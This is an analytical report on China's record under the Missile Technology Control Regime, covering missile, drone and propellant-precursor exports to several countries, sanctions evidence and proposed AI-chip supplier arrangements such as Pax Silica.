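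But neither Qatar nor Ethiopia has a nuclear weapons programme, and the threshold was meant to keep nuclear-capable missiles from countries that might acquire one. The limit also seems to have changed what Chinese engineers designed. After China accepted the "inherently capable" standard in 1994, its new export missiles had warheads just under 500 kg, which closed the gap China had exploited with the M-11. China would have had little reason to make this change if it had planned to ignore the rule.

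The sales are best described as compliance with a narrow promise. Calling them evasion would require evidence that the advertised figures are false or that buyers can easily extend the range, and no such evidence is public for the missiles sold to Qatar and Ethiopia. But the limits were written around the weight of a nuclear bomb, so they gave China no reason to refuse the sale to Ethiopia. The M-20 is accurate to about 30 metres, so it can hit an airfield with an ordinary explosive warhead. In November 2020 rebels in Ethiopia's Tigray region captured the country's whole missile force. According to Mitzer and Oliemans, they fired missiles at two Ethiopian air bases and at Asmara, the capital of Eritrea.

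In February 2026 six people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Iran was close to buying China's CM-302, a supersonic anti-ship cruise missile whose range of about 290 km is near the limit (Irish, Hafezi and Finch (2026), in *Iran Nears Deal to Buy Supersonic Anti-Ship Missiles from China*). The two countries had not agreed on a delivery date, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the talks. China's November 2000 pledge covers only ballistic missiles, so it would not apply to the CM-302 even if the missile had a longer range.

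### What members have sold: the Black Shaheen

MTCR members also design missiles around the threshold. Russia's export version of the Iskander falls below it, while the Russian army's version flies much further. Russia and India advertise their BrahMos cruise missile at 290 km. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011) quotes a passage in which a Russian general said that Moscow was "not keen" to sell the missile to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range.

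The most contested sale by members was of the Black Shaheen, a stealthy cruise missile that France and Britain supplied to the United Arab Emirates. It was a modified Storm Shadow, which aircraft launch against ground targets. According to Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles*, the Emirates ordered 600 in 1997, and the makers cut the range to 290 km and certified the payload at under 500 kg.

The dispute was mainly about how to measure range. A jet engine burns more fuel in the dense air near the ground, so a cruise missile that flies low all the way covers less distance than one that flies high. France and Britain calculated the range at sea level and got less than 300 km. The sale went ahead even though the United States, which calculated the range at altitude and got more than 400 km, considered it a violation, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports.

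China defended the M-11 in much the same way, by choosing the measurement that suited it. Britain and France arguably had the weaker defence, because they had helped found the regime, while China's promise may not have covered the M-11 at all.

In 2002, at American urging, the members closed the gap in the rules by agreeing to measure the range of cruise missiles and drones one way, using the most fuel-efficient flight profile. But Arms Control Wonk describes strong circumstantial evidence that Britain later agreed to sell Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, probably in 2009, with hardly any public protest. The clearer definition made the range harder to dispute but did not stop a member that wanted to sell.

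Members have also been stricter than the numerical limits required. Barrie, writing in Flight International, reported that Britain's defence ministry rejected GEC-Marconi's first design for the same Emirati order because its range could be increased too easily, and the company had to revise it. Numerical limits cannot replace this kind of judgement, and little is known about whether Chinese officials apply it.

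The biggest difference between the M-11 and the Black Shaheen was the penalty. The United States punished Chinese companies over M-11 components, while American missile sanctions generally exempt exports authorised by an MTCR member. A Chinese official could fairly complain that Washington applied its rules unequally. This does not excuse China's sales, but it weakens the claim that only members keep to the rules.

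### Armed drones

Drones are subject to the same test as missiles. Range under the Annex does not depend on a drone's data link, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the test by fitting a short-range radio. Any drone that can stay in the air for a day can easily fly more than 300 km, so payload is the deciding figure.

China has been a major exporter of armed drones since 2011, according to a university study summarised in DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020). Janes (2020) names the CH-4, CH-5, Wing Loong I and Wing Loong II as the successful models and lists Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as customers. Jordan also bought the CH-4. The payloads below are approximate and come from the makers' advertising.

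| Drone | Payload | Buyers include | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong I | 200 kg | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, UAE | II |
| CH-4 | 345 kg | Algeria, Indonesia, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia | II |
| Wing Loong II | 480 kg | Saudi Arabia, UAE | II, but very close to I |
| CH-5 | 1,000 kg | Unclear | I |

The Wing Loong II is hard to classify because the 480 kg figure covers only the weapons it carries. Payload under the Annex also includes mission equipment such as cameras and sensors, which could push the total over 500 kg. If the airframe allowed it, an operator could replace some of the fuel with extra payload and still fly 300 km.

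Exporting the CH-5 drone would be hard to reconcile with China's 1992 pledge, which covered the regime's range and payload limits for both missiles and drones. The later pledges do not cover drones, and China's own regulations would not require officials to start from a presumption that the export should be denied.

#### Did the MTCR hand the market to China?

Before Washington loosened its policy, American companies could sell large drones only to Australia, France and Britain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales*. Justin Bronk, a British defence analyst, said in Voice of America's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019) that China had filled the gap. He thought Chinese drones were less capable than the American Predator and Reaper but available to almost anyone. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) notes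 that the Wing Loong II is faster than the older Predator and carries more. The Reaper is larger than both.

American policy explains at least as much of China's success in selling drones as the MTCR does, although the Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power research group, blamed the regime for driving America's security partners to China. The MTCR's presumption of denial applied to the Reaper, but members could sell a drone the size of a CH-4 after a case-by-case review. The Obama administration's 2015 export policy added its own strict conditions on military drone sales. Turkey, also an MTCR member, built a large export business with smaller armed drones in the same period.

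#### How Washington changed its reading

The United States has loosened its interpretation of the MTCR three times without changing the text. The first change, in July 2020, reclassified slower drones. CSIS says exporters still faced delays because the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance.

In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. The change covered missiles as well as drones, but it kept the presumption of denial and still excluded factories. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. One American official told Reuters that the aim was to become the leading drone supplier instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track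 Drone Sales*).

The last change brings American practice on large drones closer to China's written rules. By treating large drones like strike aircraft, Washington also partly concedes the old Chinese complaint that the MTCR did not cover those aircraft. The United States still sets tighter conditions on how buyers use the drones, but it would find it hard to criticise China for selling a CH-5 while offering Reapers on similar terms. According to Reuters, the new policy could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

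### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has also bought Chinese missiles that far exceeded the MTCR limits. In the 1980s, after the United States refused to sell it a comparable weapon, it bought the DF-3, a liquid-fuel missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. A Chinese Communist Party periodical later reported that the two sides first met secretly in Malaysia. The sale became public in 1988, before China had made any pledge on the MTCR, so it shows what China was willing to sell without one.

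In its next recorded decision, China refused Saudi Arabia's 1997 request for replacement missiles, according to Rasmussen. Like the cancelled Syrian contract, this refusal suggests that a clear promise could stop a profitable sale of complete missiles.

#### The report of DF-21s

In 2014 *Newsweek* reported that Saudi Arabia had bought DF-21s from China in 2007. The DF-21 is a more accurate, solid-fuel missile, and its range is also far above 300 km. The magazine said Washington had quietly agreed to the sale on condition that American intelligence officers could check that the missiles were unable to carry nuclear warheads.

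Bondaz and colleagues found the reported sale difficult to verify. A supporting statement attributed to a retired Saudi general later proved unreliable, and Chinese experts doubted that the sale had happened. It may have happened, but the evidence is weak.

If the sale did happen, it broke China's promises even with the nuclear capability removed, because the 1994 ban also covered conventionally armed missiles. But if the United States consented to the sale, it can hardly accuse China of breaking a promise to it.

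#### The factory near Dawadmi

The evidence of Chinese help with missile production is much stronger. In late 2018 researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found what looked like a solid-fuel missile plant near Dawadmi, in central Saudi Arabia. It resembled Chinese plants. They published the finding in early 2019, and CNN then reported that American intelligence knew of the site and that the Trump administration had tried to keep it from Congress.

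The best evidence of production is satellite imagery showing that waste propellant was burned at the site between 26 October and 2 November 2021. Making solid rocket motors leaves waste propellant, which is explosive, so factories burn it in open pits. Lewis and Schmerler (2021), in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, called the burn the first unambiguous sign that the plant was working.

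In December 2021, three sources told CNN that American intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia was making ballistic missiles with Chinese help. The Week's *Satellite images of missile factory put China Saudi Arabia arms ties back* (2021) quotes CNN's account of classified intelligence on several large transfers of sensitive missile technology. *Saudis Begin Making Ballistic Missiles With Chinese Help* (Malsin and Said, 2021) cites Saudi advisers and officials familiar with the intelligence, who said the technology came from the Chinese military. If so, the Chinese state supplied it directly, and Beijing could not blame a company for evading its controls.

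China's foreign ministry replied that such cooperation broke no international law, according to The New Arab's *China assisting Saudi Arabia in producing ballistic missiles, US intelligence experts believe*. That is true, since no treaty forbids it, but the reply does not address whether China kept its own promise. It also stops short of China's flat denials about the M-11.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength | Would it break a pledge? |
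|---|---|---|---|
| China sold DF-3s in the 1980s | Widely documented, including in China | Established | No, it came before the pledges |
| China sold DF-21s in 2007 | One magazine report, with doubtful support | Weak | Yes, though perhaps with US consent |
| Saudi Arabia was making solid-fuel missiles by late 2021 | Satellite images of the plant and burn pit | Strong | Not by itself |
| China helped with that production | Plant design and leaked US intelligence | Fairly strong | Only if the missiles exceed the threshold |
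| The missiles can carry 500 kg for 300 km | No published measurements | Unknown | Yes, if China helped |

The case against China depends on the last row, because the November 2000 pledge covers only missiles above the threshold. Lewis and Schmerler could not tell what the plant was making. They noted signs that Ukraine had been helping Saudi Arabia with the Grom-2, which has a range of about 300 km, and that China might be helping to produce that missile or another.

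If the plant makes missiles the size of the BP-12A, China may have kept to the letter of its pledge while giving Saudi Arabia the means to build larger ones later. An MTCR member would have to review the export of such a plant as a Category II item. If the plant makes a successor to the DF-3, China has clearly broken its promise, and the export would also fall under the MTCR's ban on supplying factories for Category I missiles. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Saudi Arabia already had missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km and had asked China to replace them.

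## Chinese companies supplying missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea since 2004

Since 2004, most American complaints about China's missile exports have concerned parts, metals and chemicals, which Chinese companies have sold mainly to Iran but also to Pakistan and North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service, official US reports indicate that the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems itself. The dispute is now over how far the government is responsible for these companies' sales.

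### Karl Lee

The best known of these suppliers is Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reports that his companies supplied Iran's missile programme with gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite cylinders, high-strength steel and high-grade aluminium alloy from 2006 until at least 2014. The buyers allegedly included subsidiaries of two Iranian state arms organisations that were under United Nations sanctions.

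Such goods are hard for a new missile industry to make well. The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) lists maraging steel, a very strong nickel-rich alloy, as well as accurate gyroscopes and accelerometers. Accelerometers measure how much speed a missile has gained. Dense graphite survives the heat in a rocket nozzle and on the tip of a re-entry vehicle. The annex lists fine-grained graphite if it has a density of at least 1.72 grams per cubic centimetre, is usable for those parts, and is large enough to machine into, for example, a cylinder 120 mm across and 50 mm long.

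All these are Category II items. China's own 2002 list also covers gyroscopes and special steels, so Li needed Chinese licences for goods that met its thresholds. His business therefore did not depend on a gap between the two lists.

#### Sanctions and indictments

The United States had already penalised Li's main company, LIMMT, in September 2004. In 2006 the Treasury barred LIMMT from doing business in the United States without a licence, and on 7 April 2009 it barred Li on the same terms. Manhattan's district attorney indicted him that day on 118 counts of misusing New York banks.

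Li went on trading through front companies, many of which gave LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. In April 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a federal indictment and said that the front companies had carried out more than 165 dollar transactions since 2006, worth about $8.5 million, or about $52,000 each on average. Some were sales to American companies. The seven counts were for breaches of US sanctions, money laundering and fraud, rather than for exporting missile parts as such, because the dollar payments had given American courts jurisdiction.

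Prosecutors also seized about $6.9 million. They could not seize the money Li's companies kept in Chinese banks, but US law let them take an equivalent sum from those banks' correspondent accounts, which the banks held in the United States to handle dollars. Nobody accused the banks of wrongdoing. The seizure gave Chinese banks a reason to turn Li's companies away, even if their own government took no action. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest or conviction.

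A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, objected to the United States using its domestic law against Chinese companies and citizens, and warned that this would harm cooperation on non-proliferation. He added that China would deal seriously with violations of its own laws. The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man* dates the first American request for action against Li to about 2006, years before Qin's statement.

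#### Did China jail him?

China may eventually have arrested Li. Krzyzaniak describes a 2023 German documentary in which a neighbour in Dalian told undercover journalists that Li had gone to jail. Li's older brother said he could not reach him. The film suggests that Li was arrested in 2019, but its evidence is circumstantial.

If China did imprison Li for his exports, the penalty was much harsher than any it has announced for missile-related trade, but it did not shut down his network. In May 2023 American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with supplying isostatic graphite, the dense kind used in nozzles, to Iran from March 2019 or earlier until September 2022. The graphite allegedly came from Sinotech Dalian, a manufacturer in Li's network whose website offered grades above the MTCR thresholds.

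The film crew found Sinotech's factory empty and rusting in August 2021. Krzyzaniak thinks the factory was still working, because a satellite image from October showed a lorry by its warehouse and company records listed at least eight employees in 2023, but this evidence is thin. The dates in the indictment are better evidence that the network outlasted Li's reported arrest, since a trader can sell graphite from stock without a working factory.

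### Rocket fuel for Iran, 2025–26

Li sold components in fairly small lots, but rocket fuel ingredients such as sodium perchlorate, the raw material for ammonium perchlorate, are shipped in bulk. The missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by gCaptain, says that China has been a primary source of sodium perchlorate for Iran's missiles since at least the mid-2000s. The trade drew wide attention in early 2025, when two Iranian ships, the Golbon and the Jairan, carried a large consignment to the port of Bandar Abbas.

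| Period | Reported amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1,000 tonnes | Two named ships and European intelligence estimates |
| From 29 September 2025 | About 2,000 tonnes in 10 to 12 shipments | European intelligence sources |
| Early 2026 | About 1,000 tonnes | Reported transfer through Chinese intermediaries |
| March and early April 2026 | Unknown; four ships reached Iran | Ship tracking, satellite images and expert judgement |

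The figure of 1,000 tonnes in the third row comes from the NESA Center's *China Support to Iran Since 12 Day War* (2026), and may include some of the cargo in the fourth row. The four ships docked in Iran after the war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Yan (2026), in *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles*, reports that all four had sailed from Gaolan, a port in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai that has some of the country's largest chemical storage terminals. The ships belonged to Iran's state shipping line and were already under sanctions.

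#### How many missiles is that?

To make ammonium perchlorate, a factory can react sodium perchlorate with ammonium chloride, which leaves common salt as a by-product:

NaClO₄ + NH₄Cl → NH₄ClO₄ + NaCl

The two perchlorates have almost the same molecular weight, about 122 for the sodium compound and 117 for the ammonium one, so 1,000 tonnes of the first yields at most about 960 tonnes of the second. Ammonium perchlorate makes up 70 per cent of the standard fuel load in most of Iran's solid-fuel missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *More Iranian Ships Inbound with Ballistic Missile Propellant*. The total amount of fuel is therefore about:

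960 t / 0.70 ≈ 1,370 t

European intelligence sources estimated that the early 2025 shipment was enough for 200 to 260 missiles, or 5 to 7 tonnes of fuel each. The same shipment would fuel more than 450 missiles if each needed only 3 tonnes, like the invented missile used earlier to explain range, and about 90 if each needed 15 tonnes. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on which missiles Iran decides to build.

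Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimated in a letter that the 2,000 tonnes shipped from September 2025 was enough for about 500 missiles, which is close to the European ratio. These figures cover only fuel, and Iran also needs motor casings, guidance systems and working factories. The Diplomat's *What Is Iran Doing With 1000 Tons of Sodium Perchlorate From China* (2025) took the first consignment as a sign that Iran had repaired enough of the damage from Israeli strikes in October 2024 to need raw materials again.

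#### A chemical on neither list

The MTCR Annex, like China's list, covers ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate. The Annex controls other perchlorates only when they are mixed with powdered metal or a similar fuel. The law firm Willkie (2025) draws the same distinction in its summary of the American sanctions, describing ammonium perchlorate as the controlled chemical.

The Annex controls the technology for producing the propellant materials it lists. A Chinese engineer who taught Iranians to make ammonium perchlorate would therefore be exporting something the regime restricts, but a merchant who sold them 1,000 tonnes of the raw material would not.

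China could close this gap by adding sodium perchlorate to its own export control list, without joining the MTCR. ChemLinked's *China Issues 2023 Catalogue of Dual-use Items and Technologies* reports that exporters have needed a licence for potassium perchlorate since January 2023. China does not seem to have done the same for sodium perchlorate, although factories can make both of the controlled perchlorates from it. According to Iran International, sodium perchlorate also appears to fall outside the revived UN sanctions on Iran.

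If China's promise to follow the MTCR guidelines mainly covers listed goods, these shipments may not break it. Chinese officials can truthfully say that they control dual-use items strictly while companies export a chemical that is not on the list. Any pledge tied to a list has this weakness, because the buyer can order an unlisted precursor and do the last production step at home. MTCR members' lists have the same gap, but members can use their catch-all controls to close it.

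China's catch-all rule may not cover the chemical, because it applies only to goods for "direct" use in a missile programme. The pledge of November 2000 is more likely to cover it, because it ruled out help "in any way" and promised special care over unlisted items. Some of the fuel presumably goes into Iranian missiles that exceed the pledge's thresholds. China could argue that the pledge concerned the government's own assistance, not private sales.

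That reply is more convincing for the first consignment than for the later ones. By the end of April 2025 the United States had publicly named the chemical and several of the companies involved. The Chinese government could then have warned exporters, added sodium perchlorate to its list, or told customs to hold the cargo, as the 2024 dual-use regulations allowed. It seems to have done none of these effectively, since 2,000 tonnes were reported from September onwards.

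In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Iranian company had ordered ammonium perchlorate, the listed chemical, from Lion Commodities Holdings of Hong Kong. The order was enough for an estimated 800 missiles, but the report does not prove that it was delivered. According to FDD (2025), a Washington research group, China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing of the contract. A shipment from the mainland would have needed a licence if the particles were fine enough, and Hong Kong bases its own control list on those of all four regimes.

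#### The sanctions of 2025 and 2026

On 29 April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned six companies and six people in Iran and China for obtaining propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which run most of the country's missile programme. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Steps Up Imports of Chinese Rocket Fuel Material* names five Chinese companies, including China Chlorate Tech and Shenzhen Amor Logistics. Besides sodium perchlorate, the network allegedly bought dioctyl sebacate, which makes solid fuel less brittle.

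Two weeks later, on 14 May, the Treasury listed six more organisations in China and four Chinese citizens. It accused them of helping Iran to produce critical missile materials at home. Making these materials itself would end Iran's dependence on ships that others can track. Chinese companies had given Pakistan similar help in the 1990s.

In April 2026 the State Department reported that "entities in China" were Iran's primary source of a range of equipment, goods and technology for its ballistic missiles. The finding does not mean that China supplies most of what goes into an Iranian missile, and it is not an accusation that the Chinese government made the sales.

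The Treasury imposed more sanctions during the war. On 8 May it listed Hitex Insulation, a Chinese company, for selling carbon fibre and other aerospace materials to the Revolutionary Guards' missile and space force, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026). On 10 June the Treasury listed nine people and organisations from the mainland and Hong Kong over finance and weapons purchases for Iran's armed forces. In August it acted against a procurement network linked to China and Hong Kong that it said supported nuclear research and ballistic missiles.

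The US sanctions of 29 September covered ten people and organisations, some of them in China, Hong Kong and Pakistan, according to Al-Monitor's *US sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran* (2026). Another Reuters report put the number at 13. The June and September measures concerned weapons and components in general, so they should not all count as evidence about missile fuel.

China's response hardly varied. After the June measures, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected "illegal unilateral sanctions" that he said had no basis in international law or authorisation from the UN Security Council (Zhao, 2026, *China opposes US sanctions over Iran-related claims*). He repeated the point in August and added that economic warfare would only fuel tensions (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 25, 2026*).

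China can fairly say that it never agreed to these American laws. That is an objection to the punishment, and it does not address whether a company made the sale or whether the sale broke China's promises.

In May 2026 China went beyond statements when its commerce ministry forbade anyone in China to comply with American sanctions on five companies that had bought or processed Iranian oil. This was the first use of China's 2021 rules for resisting foreign laws. The order does not cover missile goods, but a similar one could. If one did, Chinese banks and shippers would have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing their American business.

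### Rocket motors for Pakistan

The United States has also kept accusing Chinese companies of supplying Pakistan's missile programme. It imposed sanctions on three companies in October 2023 and on three in April 2024, both times over what it called "missile-applicable items". In September 2024 it penalised another Chinese organisation for helping Pakistan obtain equipment to test large-diameter rocket motors. A wider motor holds more fuel, so the equipment suggests Pakistan wanted bigger missiles.

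These cases are smaller than the Iranian ones, but they bear more directly on China's pledges. The 1998 South Asia statement covered Pakistan's nuclear-capable missiles and does not depend on a control list. In it, China promised to *prevent* exports, so the pledge also covers sales by private companies. If the American account of the test equipment is right, China failed to keep this promise, whether the seller was state-owned or private.

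### Trucks for North Korea

In 2011 the state-owned Hubei Sanjiang Space Wanshan Special Vehicle Company exported 16-wheel WS51200 vehicles to North Korea, described in the paperwork as off-road trucks. North Korea later paraded its KN-08, a missile designed for intercontinental range, on what appear to be the same vehicles. Mobile launchers can be hidden and moved before firing, which makes them much harder to destroy than fixed launch pads.

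Bondaz and colleagues, drawing on the UN experts who investigated the case, point out that Wanshan belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, the state group that makes China's short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. A subsidiary of that group should have recognised that North Korea could use a very large off-road truck as a missile launch vehicle. China's control list covered missile launch vehicles in 2011. If Wanshan's vehicles counted as ordinary trucks, only the catch-all rule could have required an export licence.

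The case against Sinotruk, a state-owned manufacturer, is weaker. In 2017 North Korea paraded another missile on a smaller truck, with Sinotruk's logo visible under a coat of paint. China told the UN experts that the company had exported civilian all-wheel-drive trucks between 2010 and 2014, when no Security Council embargo covered them. Many countries sell trucks of this size, and Sinotruk had less reason than Wanshan to suspect a military use.

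China's rules for North Korea have become much more explicit since the Wanshan sale. The Ministry of Commerce's *Prohibition of Dual Use Exports to North Korea* (2013) lists banned exports, and its missile section is based on UN resolutions that China had voted for. China was thus willing to ban a detailed list of missile-related goods for a neighbour and ally once it had accepted a UN mandate. Enforcement remained a problem. In July 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on another network of people and companies in China that it said was buying for North Korea's missile and space programmes.

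### What a sanctions notice proves

Nearly all these cases rest partly on American sanctions notices. US officials can issue a notice without first proving the charge in court, and they rarely publish the intelligence behind it. A notice is reasonable evidence that the US government believes a company took part in a deal, and it may give useful names and dates.

But a sanctions notice may not show that anything arrived. The three companies penalised in October 2023, for example, were described as "working to supply" Pakistan. Even an accurate notice seldom establishes whether the seller knew how the item would be used, whether it was on a Chinese export-control list, or whether any Chinese official knew of the sale.

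The total number of organisations under US restrictions is even less informative about missile supply. The US Treasury's Iran-related sanctions covered 366 organisations in China and Hong Kong on 13 November 2025, according to Ayres, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *China-Iran Fact Sheet*. Those sanctions also cover oil and banking, so the figure is not a count of missile suppliers. The US Commerce Department had separately restricted exports to more than 100 organisations there over eight years for helping Iran evade export controls.

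An indictment is better evidence because it usually describes particular transactions that a defendant can contest. The indictment of Qiao identifies two wire transfers of several thousand dollars each and the Chinese company that received them. But Li has never faced an American court, and the Justice Department calls its charges against him "merely accusations". Qiao was still at large in 2023.

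The evidence on sodium perchlorate is more varied than most, with named ships, port records, satellite images and both European and American sources. It is weaker on the cargo, which reporters and officials have mostly inferred. The United States wrongly inferred the cargo of the Yinhe in 1993. Some of the sourcing is also vague. The Maritime Executive notes that the *Wall Street Journal* attributed one report only to "officials" in Washington, who may not have been American.

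Until 2018, China's customs service allowed the release of detailed import and export data, which foreign investigators used to track sensitive goods. Bondaz and colleagues recommend that China publish more detail again, at least on its trade with Iran and North Korea.

American reporting also has gaps. The State Department's 2019 report on compliance with arms control agreements said Chinese companies had supplied MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan during 2018. The 2023 edition said most of the cases the United States had raised with China in 2022 remained unresolved. The 2024 and 2025 editions do not address Chinese missile transfers.

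That silence is poor evidence that the trade stopped. The 2024 and 2025 editions of a different State Department report still described Chinese companies and individuals trying to supply missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. The department more probably changed what it puts in the compliance report, but outsiders no longer have a regular public account of which complaints China has resolved.

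### Who is responsible?

Bondaz and colleagues, writing for a French research foundation, sort China's missile exports into three modes. In the first, the state openly sells complete missiles or major subsystems because its international obligations allow it. In the second, undeclared assistance, state-owned companies send parts or experts, or label goods as civilian, because an open sale would be awkward. In the third, China tolerates foreign procurement agents on its territory even though its obligations specifically prohibit their trade.

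Under this scheme, the sale of missiles to Qatar was a direct transfer, and the study treats the North Korean trucks as undeclared assistance. Li's business was a case of toleration. The propellant shipments are also closest to toleration, although the chemical was not on any list.

The scheme is useful for describing what happened, but it assumes that Beijing chooses the method that suits it. The evidence looks the same whether an official missed a shipment or let it through. The study acknowledges this, and says that whether agents evade the Chinese authorities or have their consent is ultimately a moot point, because the goods arrive either way. The distinction makes no difference to Iran's neighbours, but it matters to a government deciding how to respond, because training and shared intelligence help only an authority that wants to enforce its rules.

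Weak government control is a plausible explanation for these sales. China's chemical and engineering industries are enormous, so they attract buyers from every sanctioned missile programme, and officials had to find payments as small as Li's among ordinary trade. Even state ownership did not guarantee control. According to Bondaz and colleagues, before the 2020 export control law the big state missile companies held the same rank in the Communist Party's system as the foreign and commerce ministries, which were supposed to check their exports. The foreign ministry may not have known about some secret arms sales.

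Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, accepted in 2017 that the transfers might not be state-sponsored. But he said that China had not devoted the "priority, effort, or resources" to stopping them, and that after 20 years of this "it becomes a choice". His argument is persuasive when the government knows who the seller is, as with Li, whom American officials had been complaining to China about for some 13 years before his reported arrest. The argument is less persuasive for small traders nobody had identified, since even a determined government would miss some of them.

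The Chinese government most likely tolerated the propellant trade after April 2025. Weak enforcement is a poor explanation here too, because sanctioned ships of the Iranian state line loaded at a large Chinese port during a widely reported war, and they carried a chemical that the US government had been complaining about for almost a year. Chinese authorities can stop such a ship far more easily than they can find a parcel of gyroscopes. However, no public evidence shows that the government ordered or arranged the sales.

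China could easily test this by requiring a licence for sodium perchlorate, as it did for potassium perchlorate in 2023. If large cargoes still reached Iran after that, there would be a much stronger case that weak enforcement was the cause.

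## Proposals for an AI supplier club, and how far the missile record applies

AI has no equivalent of the MTCR, because no group of states has yet agreed on a control list and rules for applying it. The closest arrangements are the chip controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands arranged outside Wassenaar, and Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025. Some researchers and company leaders want a tighter arrangement. They disagree most about China, which some would exclude and others would make a joint founder.

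### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which probably attended the summit without signing that day. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and The National (2026) counted 24 members that month.

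On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect two kinds of asset. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposed five working groups.

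An exporter could not use these definitions to work out whether a particular chip needs a licence. The declaration has no presumption of denial and no duty to report refusals. It also does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

The most practical part may be a customs project. In August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification platform, starting in Panama, and described a commitment of up to $50 million. The platform would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious cargo. The MTCR has never had anything similar, and the platform could help against chip smuggling even if the members never agree on a control list.

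The older regimes consist mainly of exporters, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds that Pax Silica chooses members for what they can contribute, including money. Qatar and the Emirates matter more as investors and chip buyers than as chipmakers. Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, was not among the ten signatories in November. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had not signed either but was expected to within days.

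The declaration does not name China. But according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators have called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Chinese officials evidently see it that way too. The day after the signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form small, closed and exclusive circles (金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026)). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

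China objected to Pax Silica before the group had any rules, whereas it made much the same complaint about the MTCR only after that regime had published its rules. Pax Silica is not known to have offered China any status like that of an MTCR adherent. India is already a member of Pax Silica, so if the group ever admits members by consensus, India could veto China's membership, as it can in the MTCR.

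### Proposals that go further

At a closed-door lunch during the 2026 G7 summit, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged leaders to set up a trade framework for chips and critical components that excludes China. He also wanted "structured access" to frontier models, or controls on who may use the strongest systems and on what terms. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also lobbied for a US-led coalition. Both companies compete with Chinese developers, so they have a commercial interest in the plan as well as a security argument for it.

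The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a more detailed scheme, a Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A country could import state-of-the-art chips only if a new international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would get a unique number in a registry. Auditors would later trace chips between owners and make random checks, and the chips might eventually carry security features. China could in principle qualify by accepting the agency's safeguards, but it would start outside the agreement because the scheme builds on the present export controls.

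*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks chips to verify compliance. The proposal is closer to an arms control treaty than to a supplier regime, because the leading powers would restrain themselves as well as their customers.

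| Arrangement | What it would restrict | Members | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Nothing listed yet; "sensitive technologies" in general | 24 in June 2026; ten signed the November text | Unnamed, but probably the main concern |
| Amodei's G7 proposal | Chips, critical components, access to frontier models | A US-led coalition | Excluded from the chip trade |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | State-of-the-art AI chips | Countries with certified AI regulation | Could qualify |
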